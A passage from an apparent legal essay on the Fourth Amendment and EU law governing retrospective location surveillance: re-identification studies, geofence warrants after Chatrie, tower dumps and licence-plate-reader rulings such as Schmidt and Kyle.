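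Surveillance law often uses arbitrary numbers, such as the thirty-day limit on American wiretap orders. But Congress chose that limit, and a legislature does not have to derive its figures from a general principle. Kerr's objection is strongest against judges who set a number of days and much weaker against a statute that sets one. His own method has also become more accepted. Since *Chatrie*, courts rarely need to count days for phone location records. They still have to count days for plate readers and cameras, if they apply the mosaic theory to them at all.

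### Measuring a mosaic

*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, measured how much location data it takes to single out one person. The activists in Baltimore relied on the study, and the Fourth Circuit summarises it. The researchers used fifteen months of phone records from about 1.5 million people, with names removed and locations logged by the hour. They picked random points from one person's record, each a place and a time, and counted how many people in the data matched all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of people. Ali Farzanehfar and colleagues estimated in 2021 that four points would still single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million.

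A simple calculation shows why so few points are needed. Suppose a city has 600,000 people and any given point, such as being on a particular block between 8 and 9 a.m., fits one person in a hundred. If the points are independent, each new one divides the number of candidates by a hundred. In reality they are not independent, because people who live on the same street tend to use the same station and shops. The last column therefore divides the candidates by only ten for each point after the first.

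| Points known | Other people who fit, independent points | Other people who fit, overlapping routines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.00006 | 0.6 |

An average of 0.6 means there is about a 55 percent chance that nobody else fits. Overlapping routines therefore raise the number of points needed from three to five, which is still very small. The example also assumes that the archive covers everyone and that no point is wrong. One mistaken sighting could eliminate the right person.

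Naming the owner of a record that has been singled out requires knowing a few of the person's movements from another source, such as a home address. The phone records were also easier to link over time than Baltimore's aerial images. Every entry for a phone already carried the same code, while an analyst had to work out which dot in today's images matched a dot in yesterday's. The Fourth Circuit therefore went too far when it called the source of the data "entirely irrelevant". Its own example of following a dot home is better evidence than the phone records that police could identify people from the air.

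Dániel Kondor and colleagues (2018), whom the court also cites, ran a test closer to what an investigator does. They tried to match people across two sets of records covering millions of travellers, one from a phone network and one from transit cards. For people who made three or four trips a day, they expected to find the right match about 17 percent of the time after one week and more than 55 percent after four. The longer period helped mainly because it increased the number of moments that appeared in both sets. With more frequent records, the same success rate would take fewer days.

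These studies measure identification, whereas the mosaic theory is mostly about what police learn once they know whose record they have. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes how he and three colleagues looked for a scientific basis for the theory and for the point at which a mosaic forms. Their paper, *When Enough Is Enough*, reviewed experiments in which software inferred personal facts from phone data. In one, the accuracy of guesses about people's ethnicity barely improved for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks. Software became much better at identifying someone's partner after just five days.

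Bellovin and his colleagues saw such jumps as support for a legal line and as a reply to Scalia's complaint that nobody had explained why four weeks was too long. The jumps show why duration can matter, but they occur at very different times for different facts, so they don't support any single limit. A five-day limit, chosen to protect relationships, would be far stricter than necessary to protect ethnicity, and a four-week limit would leave relationships exposed.

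### What better inference does to a fixed number of days

Those jumps also depend on the software, and they reflect methods from the early 2010s. If newer software can infer the same fact from fewer points, police reach it sooner, and a limit that used to prevent the inference no longer does. The same happens if the number of points per day goes up. In the example with overlapping routines, a detective needs about five sightings to have a fair chance of singling someone out. At one useful sighting a day, a three-day limit prevents that. If software can recognise the same car or coat on cameras that were previously no help, and finds five equally informative sightings a day, one day is enough and the three-day limit no longer protects against identification.

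Face recognition and plate readers can skip this process because one good match to a known face or plate is enough to link a sighting to a person. The mosaic question for these records is only what police can infer from the sightings.

A short limit on the duration of surveillance still prevents police from documenting a person's routines, even if it no longer prevents them from predicting those routines. Two days of records cannot show that a man goes to church every week. Software might guess it from his neighbourhood and the people he meets, but the guess could be wrong, and a wrong guess may harm him in ways an accurate record would not.

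AI also affects the legal argument in two opposite ways. In *Maynard*, the D.C. Circuit distinguished camera surveillance from GPS tracking partly because someone would have to piece the photographs together by hand. Software that does this automatically makes a camera archive much more like a GPS tracker, which strengthens the case for treating a search of the archive as a Fourth Amendment search. But if shops, landlords and neighbours commonly use the same software, a stranger is more likely to be able to reconstruct a person's movements over a month, which weakens the premise that this is unlikely.

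Courts could avoid fixed numbers by asking, as Sotomayor and the Fourth Circuit did, what the data can reveal. That test adapts as inference improves, without legislators having to amend a statute. But the result could change whenever police update their software, so an officer who runs the same three-day query in March and in September might need a warrant only the second time.

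## Geofence warrants and the case that searching the past is the greater power

An archive covers everyone who passed, including people who were on no watchlist, and police can search it later for reasons nobody had when it was recorded. Someone who attends a lawful meeting this year may interest a different government in three years, and the footage or phone record will still show they were there. Some campaigners, judges and scholars therefore consider searching the past a greater power than identifying people live, and want the law to treat it at least as strictly.

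The legal scholar Stephen Henderson compared such archives to time machines in *Fourth Amendment Time Machines* (2016), an article on how the law should respond when digital records let investigators look into the past. The comparison slightly overstates what archives can do, since police can look only where somebody had a sensor and kept its records. It also leaves out the main advantage of live identification, which is that officers can still stop the person they find.

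### The campaigners' case against retrospective identification

European campaigners put this argument to legislators while the AI Act was still a draft. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) argued that there was "no salient difference" between live and retrospective identification in human rights terms. People stay away from a protest or a clinic because they expect to be identified, and it matters little to them whether that happens at once or a month later. EDRi added that retrospective use can be worse, because authorities can "turn back the clock" and trace where a person went and whom they met over weeks, months or years. Its example was journalists who need to meet sources unobserved. Retrospective use was also far more common, so a ban on live use alone would leave most remote biometric identification untouched.

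EDRi argued that giving police extra time to review footage does not reduce these threats. That is right about the fear of being identified, but it doesn't address false matches. Supporters of stricter rules for live identification value the extra time because a detective can discover a false match before anyone confronts an innocent person.

CDT Europe's *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023), a briefing from the European arm of a digital rights group, calls the line between live and retrospective use "arbitrary". Police could film a demonstration, store the faces and identify everyone the next day, without suspecting any of them of a crime. CDT Europe would separate targeted from untargeted use. A targeted scan takes one person's face from an image and looks for it in a permitted database. An untargeted scan checks every face in a video, live or recorded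 the previous day, against a watchlist or database. CDT Europe wanted the Act to ban all untargeted scans. Each targeted scan would need prior approval from a court, which would check that police had good reason to believe the person had committed a serious crime.

The final Act also forbids "untargeted" retrospective use, but it means searches with no link to a case, such as an offence or a missing person. Suppose police investigating a murder run every face from a day's footage at a railway station against a list of known offenders. The search is linked to an offence, so it could satisfy that part of the Act. Under CDT Europe's definition it is untargeted, because the software checks everyone who used the station. The proposal is very strict, because even a search for one known suspect would count as untargeted. A detective with a good photograph of the murderer would have to look through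 the day's video by eye.

EDRi accepts this consequence. It argues that remote identification always amounts to mass surveillance, because the software has to scan everybody even if police want only one person. In its guide to the finished Act, EDRi urges national parliaments to go further than the EU did and suggests wording for a ban on remote biometric identification that doesn't mention timing.

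### *Carpenter* and the tracking of a known suspect

The same idea entered American constitutional law through phone records. *Carpenter* began with a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores. Police suspected Timothy Carpenter and, without a warrant, obtained orders for his phone companies to hand over his cell-site records. One company supplied 127 days of records, and the order to the other asked for seven days. Prosecutors said the records placed Carpenter at the scene of the robberies when they happened.

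By five votes to four, the justices held that this was a search. As the Supreme Court later explained in *Chatrie*, they built on the two concurrences in *Jones* but added two reasons specific to archives. First, phone companies log the location of every customer, so the power to track "runs against everyone" and not only against people under investigation. Second, whoever later becomes a suspect has "effectively been tailed" the whole time.

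*Carpenter* left open whether police need a warrant to get records for shorter periods or to track a phone live. The Court also expressed no view on tower dumps, in which a phone company hands over records of every phone that connected to a cell tower during a given period. Police use tower dumps to find out who was at a place, whereas in *Carpenter* they already had a suspect and wanted to know where he had been. Geofence warrants serve the same purpose as tower dumps but use much better location data.

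### The Midlothian robbery

On May 20, 2019, at about 4:50 p.m., a man at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. He then showed a gun, ordered everyone to the ground, forced the manager to open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Police learned from witnesses and security footage that he had approached from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but they found out nothing more about him.

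On June 14 they got a geofence warrant directed to Google. It covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union, which is about seventeen acres and took in the church. The Supreme Court describes three steps:

1. Google gave police the location readings, without names, of every phone in the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19 users.
2. Police picked nine of them. Google supplied those users' readings from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., including places outside the circle.
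3. Police picked three of the nine, and Google disclosed their names and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Justice Samuel Alito noted that the evidence at stake could include a matching gun, a confession and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller.

The warrant also exposed people who had nothing to do with the robbery. At the second step, police received readings that showed three users travelling to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Police had originally asked for the extra readings and account details of all 19 users, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that they shortened the list only because Google insisted. Google had developed the three steps with law enforcement officials when such demands began to increase. Bystanders therefore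 relied mainly on a procedure that Google was free to change.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police also sent these warrants to Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, but Google is the only company known to have supplied data in response. Nobody is sure how often the technique works, and the Court cited a brief by Kerr, the leading critic of the mosaic theory, on this point.

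Location History was far more detailed than the records in *Carpenter*:

| | Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A known suspect | A place and a time |
| Area in which a reading places the phone | One-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | Within about 20 meters |
| Average readings per day | 101 | 720 |
| Period at issue | Seven days | Two hours |
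| Approximate readings in that period | 700 | 60 |

The last row multiplies the daily averages by the length of each period. At these rates, one day of Location History contains about as many readings as a week of the older records. The readings are also much more precise. The smallest cell sector in *Carpenter* covered 80 acres, while a circle with a 20-meter radius covers about a third of an acre. Even if a seven-day limit had suited the older records, it would have allowed far more surveillance with the newer ones.

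### Why the Court refused a free period

The government did not seriously dispute any of this. It argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, because people reasonably expect privacy only in the pattern of their lives, and that one stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. It also relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case. Its position would have let police examine a few hours of anyone's phone location data without a warrant.

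Six justices rejected this argument on June 29, 2026, five of them in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. She answered that people want to hide single visits as well as routines, and that two hours of data is enough to show who attended a gun show or a political rally. She also argued more generally that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only to intrusions that go too far. In *Katz*, police had recorded just 18 minutes of phone calls. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house.

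Kagan's argument about hindsight matters most for time limits. Because the government can choose "exactly which few hours of movements it wants to review" from a complete record, a short limit hardly restrains it. The Supreme Court called this choice "more a practical benefit to the government" than a limit.

Suppose, as a rough example, that police may examine any two hours of a person's week without a warrant. Officers who follow the person live have to guess which of the week's 84 two-hour blocks will matter, and they will usually guess wrong. Officers with an archive can wait until they know when the crime or meeting took place and then look at that block. The limit therefore removes most of the value of live tracking but very little of the value of the archive.

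This depends on police knowing which hours matter. If a detective wants to find out whether a suspect has ever visited a certain house, a two-hour limit is an obstacle, because the visit could have been at any time in the past year. The Court replied to this in a footnote, asking whether police allowed six hours of data without a warrant could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether separate state and federal investigations would each get their own allowance. A limit on each request won't stop a detective from searching a longer period unless the number of requests is also limited.

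At oral argument, the government conceded that tracking somebody into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said this didn't matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers can't know where a phone has been until they look, so the same act has to be a search for everyone or for no one. This answers the government better than her examples of embarrassing trips, because it doesn't require judges to guess what two hours of tracking will usually reveal.

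The government also argued that Chatrie had given his location to Google. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily hand to a business. The Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. The government said that nobody needed Location History, since only about a third of Google's account holders had switched it on. The majority thought the choice was less free than the government claimed. Google repeatedly asked users to turn the service on and warned people with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but did not tell them how often it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves agreeing to some feature, and the Court was unwilling to decide constitutional protection app by app.

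The law firm note *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (ZwillGen, 2026) points out that police can no longer use a subpoena or one of the easier court orders under the Stored Communications Act to make a company hand over phone location data.

### Gorsuch's property argument and the dissents

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had searched Chatrie's data but rejected the majority's reasons. He asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two invades a reasonable expectation of privacy if an officer could lawfully follow the same person for the same time. Under his own approach, going through someone's property to find something is a search, however long it takes. He considered the records Chatrie's property even though Google stored them, just as a car still belongs to its owner after a valet takes the keys. Google's terms called the records "your"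 information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them.

This theory would strongly protect a diary-like record, but it offers much less to people recorded by someone else's cameras. They cannot edit or delete a city's footage of themselves, and would find it hard to claim they own it. The majority's concern about a complete record of everyone's movements extends more easily to cameras, although *Chatrie* did not decide that question.

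Alito's dissent distinguished this case from *Carpenter* because police had obtained two hours of data instead of a week or more, the geofence centered on a credit union, and Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. If the data showed somebody inside a private place, he would have courts exclude that part and admit the rest. He noted that under his approach police would still need a warrant for a week or more of sensitive data that people had not shared voluntarily. On the older property view, he thought Chatrie might own the records but not the fact that he had been near the credit union at a certain time.

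The most awkward question in the dissent is why location records should get more protection than bank records. Card payments show which doctors people see, which causes they support and which bars they go to. These records are also stored, cover almost everyone and go back years, yet the Court's precedents let police obtain them without a warrant. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, an analysis that welcomes the ruling, accepts that the Court has not fully explained the difference. Location records also cover places where people buy nothing, but this is a difference of degree. Anyone who thinks searchable archives are the danger has reason to want more protection for bank records too.

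Alito also objected to deciding the case at all, because the evidence would probably be admitted anyway under the good-faith exception and Google had already made the procedure obsolete. That exception lets courts admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. Alito called the majority's opinion advisory and predicted an upheaval in Fourth Amendment law.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent about whether to decide the case, so the justices split six to two on whether police had conducted a search. The second justice who found no search was Amy Coney Barrett. She accepted *Carpenter* and did not object to hearing the case, but thought Chatrie could not expect privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed. She did not join Alito's prediction of upheaval. Her position is the more modest alternative to the majority's,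 and it depends heavily on treating a tap on a setup screen as a real choice.

### Live phone tracking and the contrast with Europe

Because *Carpenter* did not rule on live tracking, courts disagreed after 2018 about whether police needed a warrant to find out where a phone was now, even though police clearly needed one to find out where it had been over the past week.

In *Sims v. State* (2019), the highest criminal court in Texas held that less than three hours of live phone tracking was not a search. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *United States v. Hammond* (2021), where officers had tracked a robbery suspect for several hours on public roads. The court considered this tracking closer to the beeper in *Knotts* than to the records in *Carpenter*. But the supreme courts of Washington (*State v. Muhammad*, 2019) and Kentucky (*Commonwealth v. Reed*, 2022) decided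 that making a phone company locate a phone live is a search.

*Chatrie* weakens the first two decisions, because both relied on how short the tracking was, but it does not overrule them. The Supreme Court described its holding as one about "historical" location information, and its point about hindsight does not apply when police watch a phone as it moves, though its point about homes does. Officers who locate a phone live cannot know beforehand whether its owner is at home, and the Court held in 1984 that even tracking a beeper inside a house is a search. A court that follows this reasoning will probably require a warrant for live tracking as well.

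European law, by contrast, started from a concern about live surveillance, and both the AI Act and *La Quadrature du Net* are stricter on it than on retrospective searches. One reason for the difference may be that the EU Court also limited what data governments can make phone companies keep, which leaves less to search. American constitutional law has no equivalent rule, so judges there have to control a much larger archive by limiting who can search it.

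The two systems agree more on stored phone data than this suggests, since *Prokuratuur* had refused to exempt short periods five years before *Chatrie* did. *Chatrie* contrasts more sharply with the AI Act, under which police will be able to run a first search for an unknown suspect's face without anybody's approval. As in Midlothian, police have a crime scene and want a name. Their search is narrower in one respect, because it starts with one person's face rather than everyone who was nearby.

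### Whether any warrant can cover everyone in an area

Police in Midlothian had a warrant, although the government argued they didn't need one. Requiring warrants therefore changes little unless courts also decide what a geofence warrant must contain, and the Supreme Court left that to the Fourth Circuit. That court must examine each of the three steps for probable cause and particularity, then decide whether the good-faith exception still allows the evidence to be used.

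Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled against the second and third steps immediately. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, but they did not have to succeed and had no criteria for choosing. They could obtain more data about more people without returning to the magistrate. This defect would be easy to fix, for example by requiring a new application before each step.

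The objection to the first step is harder to fix. Chatrie called the geofence warrant a general warrant, the kind that once let British officials search whomever they liked and that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. He argued that to find 19 phones, Google had to search the records of all 500 million Location History users. According to Just Security, he compared this to a warrant to open every safe deposit box in a bank because one of them may hold contraband. If he is right, a smaller circle or a shorter period makes no difference, because Google still has to search every user's records.

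The comparison assumes that when a company's software goes through a person's records, it counts as a search even if no human sees the result. An officer who opens a box sees what is inside, but police in Midlothian learned nothing about the users outside the circle except that they were outside it. Gorsuch gives Chatrie some support by placing the first search at the moment the government made Google go through his data. That reasoning could also apply to everyone else's data, although Gorsuch did not say so.

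In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a mail carrier, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas had already held that geofence warrants are general warrants. *Chatrie* left that ruling in place. On August 5, 2026, Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, extended it to tower dumps. *Signal Lost* (2026), an account of the decision by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes how much investigators had narrowed their request. After a magistrate judge rejected their first applications, the investigators, who were looking into gang crimes committed over fourteen months, asked for 10 to 30 minutes of records at each of six locations over two days, and only for phones that had connected to at least two of the towers.

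Reeves accepted that this method can be "uniquely effective", and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a region has 500,000 phones, and 5,000 of them connect to the relevant tower around the time of each crime. If people moved about independently, about 50 phones would appear at both of two scenes. With three scenes, fewer than one phone on average would appear at all of them, so a gang member who carried a phone to every robbery would stand out. Real commuters' movements overlap much more than this, but each additional scene still rules out most bystanders.

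The applications failed despite the narrowing because phone companies would still have to search all their records to find the overlap. Reeves held that police need probable cause for every phone in the dump, and he doubted that any tower dump application could meet that standard. The towers covered major highways, so he expected thousands or even tens of thousands of records. He acknowledged that his ruling might prevent police from solving some crimes.

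Because a rule this strict bars the method itself, no time limit makes a difference, even one of ten minutes, and neither do investigators' efforts to expose fewer people. A federal appeals court in the Midwest was more permissive in *United States v. James* (2021), accepting that police had probable cause for tower dumps after a series of robberies. Arnold & Porter stresses that Reeves's decision binds no other court. The decision may also be difficult to review, since he ruled before police had obtained any data and there was no defendant. Investigators elsewhere still use tower dumps. Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional* mentions a man whom federal agents identified through one after a string of gun store robberies in Pennsylvania.

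*Chatrie* has also influenced a decision on license plate readers, *United States v. Kyle*, as Smalley reported in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (2026). Chatrie's own case is back before the Fourth Circuit. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. In October 2026, Mealey's reported in *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) that the court had scheduled oral argument. Chatrie could win on the warrant and still lose the appeal, as Just Security notes. Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court, but the victory did not help him because police had acted in good faith.

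### Google's change of storage

Google did more than any court to end geofence searches of Location History when it moved the records to users' devices in July 2025. The records still exist, but Google no longer holds them in a single collection that it can search by place and time. Police can get a warrant to search a suspect's phone, but when they have only a crime scene, they don't know whose phone to search.

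The change therefore removed the feature that critics of archives fear most without shortening the period that records cover, and police could still investigate people they already suspected. But it depended on one company's decision about one service, and phone companies cannot easily do the same because their own equipment generates cell-site records. NC Criminal Law expects police to turn to other apps that collect location data, and under *Chatrie* police would normally need a warrant to demand that data. The ruling does not settle whether agencies can avoid the requirement by buying similar records from data brokers, who also sell them to private customers.

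## License plate readers and the case that public movements need no special limit

American drivers must display a plate that anyone can read. Most judges who have considered plate readers conclude that police may therefore photograph plates automatically, store the pictures and search them later, all without a warrant. If they are right, the Fourth Amendment gives no reason to treat live and retrospective identification of cars differently, or to limit how many days of sightings an officer may look up.

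The argument starts from *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, in which the Supreme Court held that people driving on public roads reveal their movements to anyone who wants to look. In *New York v. Class* (1986), which concerned the identification number on a car's dashboard, the Court added that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in something the law requires them to leave in plain view. An officer may stand at a junction and write down plates all day, and defenders of plate readers say a camera does the same job faster.

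Supporters of plate readers also argue that a fixed camera doesn't follow anyone. *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*, a post by Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, contrasts the company's cameras with the much more detailed phone records in *Carpenter*, which phone companies kept for up to five years. It adds that *Carpenter* did not restrict conventional cameras. A federal judge in Virginia wrote in *United States v. Martin* (2024) that plate readers capture "images of locations, not individuals". The cameras can't show where a driver went after turning off the main road.

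The remaining claim is that elected bodies can set whatever rules people want. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia develops it in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the most detailed ruling for this side. He wrote that states should be free to experiment with policing technology, and he treated Virginia's plate reader statute as some evidence of what Virginians consider reasonable, but he added that courts must not simply defer to legislators. This claim is compatible with very strict limits, since someone can believe that the Constitution allows plate readers and still vote to delete the data within minutes.

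### How one photograph serves both uses

A Flock camera is a small unit, usually with a solar panel, on a pole or traffic light. Flock operates about 120,000 of them in the United States, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. The software records each passing car's plate, make and color, along with distinguishing details such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker, and the picture then goes to a server.

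Suppose a gray pickup passes a camera in Norfolk, Virginia, at 2:10 p.m. If its plate is on a hotlist, officers get an alert with the date, time and place. If it isn't, nobody hears about the pickup, but the record stays in the database for 21 days. Five days later, a detective can find it in any of these ways:

- by typing all or part of the plate
- by describing the vehicle, without knowing the plate
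- by asking for every picture one camera took between 2 and 3 p.m.

Much like a geofence warrant, the last of these starts with a place and an hour and returns everyone who passed. The detective can then put the pickup on a custom hotlist and get an alert the next time it passes a camera, so a retrospective search can become live surveillance with the same equipment.

*Flock is different*, a commentary from the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, argues that "using Flock" covers several distinct government acts: recording every car, keeping the records, receiving a live alert, searching for an unknown vehicle by description, and reconstructing movements from several jurisdictions' data. It suggests that the Constitution may treat these acts differently. The distinction is useful for reading the case law, because a court that approves one of these acts has not necessarily approved the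 rest. Live alerts have received the least attention. Receiving one resembles an officer's watching for cars on a list of stolen vehicles, and Davis said live alerts had little relevance to the dispute in Norfolk.

Police often share access, so officers may be able to see more than their own town's cameras record. Norfolk police can also search images from 43 privately owned Flock cameras in the city. Virginia law has barred them from sharing their own data with agencies outside the state since July 2025, but in May 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa, Oklahoma, could still pull up sightings from several states.

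### *Schmidt v. Norfolk*

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, the Norfolk drivers represented by the Institute for Justice, challenged the city's entire camera network. Norfolk has 176 cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas, near freeway ramps and on the main roads into and out of the city. Some intersections have four cameras, one for each direction of travel. In four and a half months of early 2025, the cameras photographed one plaintiff's vehicle about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. The experts counted an average of two to three full plate matches per day.

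Davis divided the system into two steps, photographing and storing cars, then searching the stored images. The plaintiffs had standing to challenge the collection because it happened to them constantly, but not the searches, because police had never looked either of them up and they didn't expect it to happen. Most people in an archive likewise know that police have their records but can't show that anyone has looked at them or will, so challenges to searches mostly come from criminal defendants.

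The city argued that it should win because photographs nobody examines reveal nothing about anyone's movements. Davis thought the city would win on that basis, but he also asked what the database could reveal if police searched it. His test, taken from *Carpenter* and the Baltimore aerial surveillance case, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle*, was whether police could reconstruct all or nearly all of a person's movements.

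Davis concluded that they could not. *Carpenter*'s phone records contained 30 to 50 times as many data points per day as the camera records. On days when the cameras caught a plaintiff more than once, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart. The cameras usually missed where a trip began, where it ended and where the driver stopped. Davis compared the system to covering each of Baltimore's aerial photographs with black paper that had 75 holes in it.

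Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road, or roughly 23 miles for each cluster. That average understates how often drivers pass a camera, because the city put its cameras where traffic is heavy. The plaintiffs' numbers are better evidence for Davis's conclusion. Their cars were among the 5 percent of vehicles with the most full plate matches, yet the cameras recorded them only two or three times a day.

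The plaintiffs replied that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, as analysts in Baltimore had done. Davis answered that the planes in Baltimore had recorded complete tracks, and police needed other sources mainly to find out whose tracks they were. In Norfolk, the plate identifies the car immediately, but police don't know its path between sightings. The more work they have to do to figure out that path, he reasoned, the less the cameras can be responsible for revealing it.

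This argument is persuasive about a driver's routes but less so about their routines. At two or three sightings a day, 21 days of storage yields 42 to 63 sightings, covering each day of the week three times. That may be enough to reveal a regular appointment, though not how the driver got there. Davis accepted that a well-placed camera could link a car to a church or a business. He thought this was no worse than a lawful police camera outside the same building, and that *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case were about learning all such facts about a person, not just one.

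Davis wrote that plate readers could at some point become too intrusive, but "not today" in Norfolk. He said a city with cameras on one street corner after another might change his mind, though he found it impossible to say how many data points would be too many. The ruling is therefore narrower than the position it supports. On the purest version of that position, drivers have exposed their movements to anyone who records them, however many cameras are used.

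The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which narrowly ruled against the police in the Baltimore case. That court will also have to consider *Chatrie*, which came five months after Davis ruled. Smalley reported on October 7, 2026 that the appeal was still pending.

### Earlier rulings

Before 2026, judges had nearly always sided with the police, but often with a warning. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), police had used cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to look up a suspected heroin dealer's past crossings and to get live alerts. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not a search, because four cameras at two fixed places revealed little about his life. It also said that enough cameras in enough places would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court considered location as well as number, because a camera on a residential street or near a place of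 worship reveals more than a camera on a highway.

Unusually, *McCarthy* applied the same reasoning to live alerts. The court wrote that with enough cameras, a hotlist could tell police where a person was almost whenever that person drove, much as police can find a phone by making it signal its position. The court made the size of the camera network decisive for both live and retrospective use.

In October 2025, Virginia's Court of Appeals considered in *Commonwealth v. Church* the Norfolk network that Davis reviewed three months later. The network then had 172 cameras and kept data for 30 days. The court found it less intrusive than the cell towers in *Carpenter* or Baltimore's planes.

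In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 case about a series of robberies, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" but admitted the evidence. He found that the plate data helped police infer part of the defendant's route but left long stretches unaccounted for. According to an extract from the opinion in *N.D.Ohio*, a post on a Fourth Amendment blog, police had obtained two images in one earlier case, three locations in another, and about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks in another. The judge thought the evidence in his own case was a "qualitative leap forward" compared with most of these, and that police who kept collecting such evidence without a warrant risked having it excluded.

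His list makes the long line of police victories less impressive. A ruling that two photographs of a car are not a search is little guide to whether a month of sightings in several states is one. Pennsylvania police did win one earlier case closer to that scale, *United States v. Bowers* (2021), in which they had 106 results from 33 locations over four and a half months.

| Ruling | What the cameras provided | Result |
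|---|---|---|
| *McCarthy*, Massachusetts, 2020 | Four cameras at two bridges | No search, but a larger network could make it one |
| *Bowers*, Pennsylvania (federal), 2021 | 106 results at 33 locations in 4.5 months | No search |
| *Church*, Virginia, October 2025 | 172 cameras, with 30 days of storage | No search |
| *Schmidt*, Virginia (federal), January 2026 | 176 cameras; two to three matches a day for each plaintiff | No search, "not today" |
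| *Kyle*, Oklahoma (federal), October 2026 | More than 50 sightings in several states in a month | Search; evidence excluded |

### The California plate

In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, noticed a car with a California plate and looked it up in Flock's national database, which returned more than 50 sightings in multiple states over a month. Alaniz stopped the car, searched Flock again and questioned the driver, Melisa Kyle, about where she had been. He then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. The car was a rental (Police1, *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment*, 2026), so its plate was weak evidence even of where Kyle lived.

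Press accounts disagree about what Alaniz knew when he ran the first search. In Smalley's version, Alaniz had already seen the car change lanes without signaling. Jacob Sullum writes in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that Alaniz entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons before he had seen any violation or collected any evidence. Judge Sara Hill found no apparent reason for Alaniz's interest in the car beyond its plate.

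On October 1 she ruled that Alaniz had conducted an unconstitutional search, and she excluded the drugs from the case. She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but she was troubled that police could passively catalog everyone's movements for an extended period and then use the results "for any purpose whenever convenient". She answered the argument that cars are in plain view by saying that phones also "move in public places where people can see you". R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), a think tank's analysis, describes her as the first federal judge to find that a Flock search violated the Fourth Amendment. Her decision doesn't bind other courts.

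The arithmetic shows that the record in *Kyle* was not much longer and richer than the one in *Schmidt*, despite first appearances. The table compares both with the phone cases, using the rates in the rulings.

| | Data points per day | Period | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, phone | 101 | 127 days | 12,900 |
| *Chatrie*, phone | 720 | 2 hours | 60 |
| *Schmidt*, plates | 2 to 3 | 21 days | 42 to 63 |
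| *Kyle*, plates | About 2 | 1 month | More than 50 |

A search for either Norfolk plaintiff would have returned about as many sightings as Alaniz got for Kyle. That is also about as many data points as the two hours of phone data in *Chatrie*, though the Norfolk sightings would have been spread over three weeks. The number of sightings therefore can't explain why the two judges disagreed. Kyle's sightings covered several states rather than one city, and an officer had actually looked at them, for almost no reason. Also, only Hill had *Chatrie* to rely on.

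### The reply from Alabama

Within two months, a federal judge in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity asked Judge Bill Lewis to exclude evidence from a plate reader search. Lewis refused in late November, relying on the rule from *Knotts* that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements between places. He wrote that a database search gives police a snapshot of a car at one moment, and only if the driver has passed a camera.

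Lewis also criticized Hill for speculating when she warned that growing networks could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a city, missing no vehicle. In words that closely follow *Martin*, Lewis wrote that a court "must rule on the facts as they are". That is a fair objection to the drone comparison, but it doesn't defeat Hill's ruling, because Alaniz did have the month of travel and the 50 sightings on his screen. Lewis's description of a snapshot also fits one sighting better than a search that returns dozens in order.

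### Density, length of history and the reason for a search

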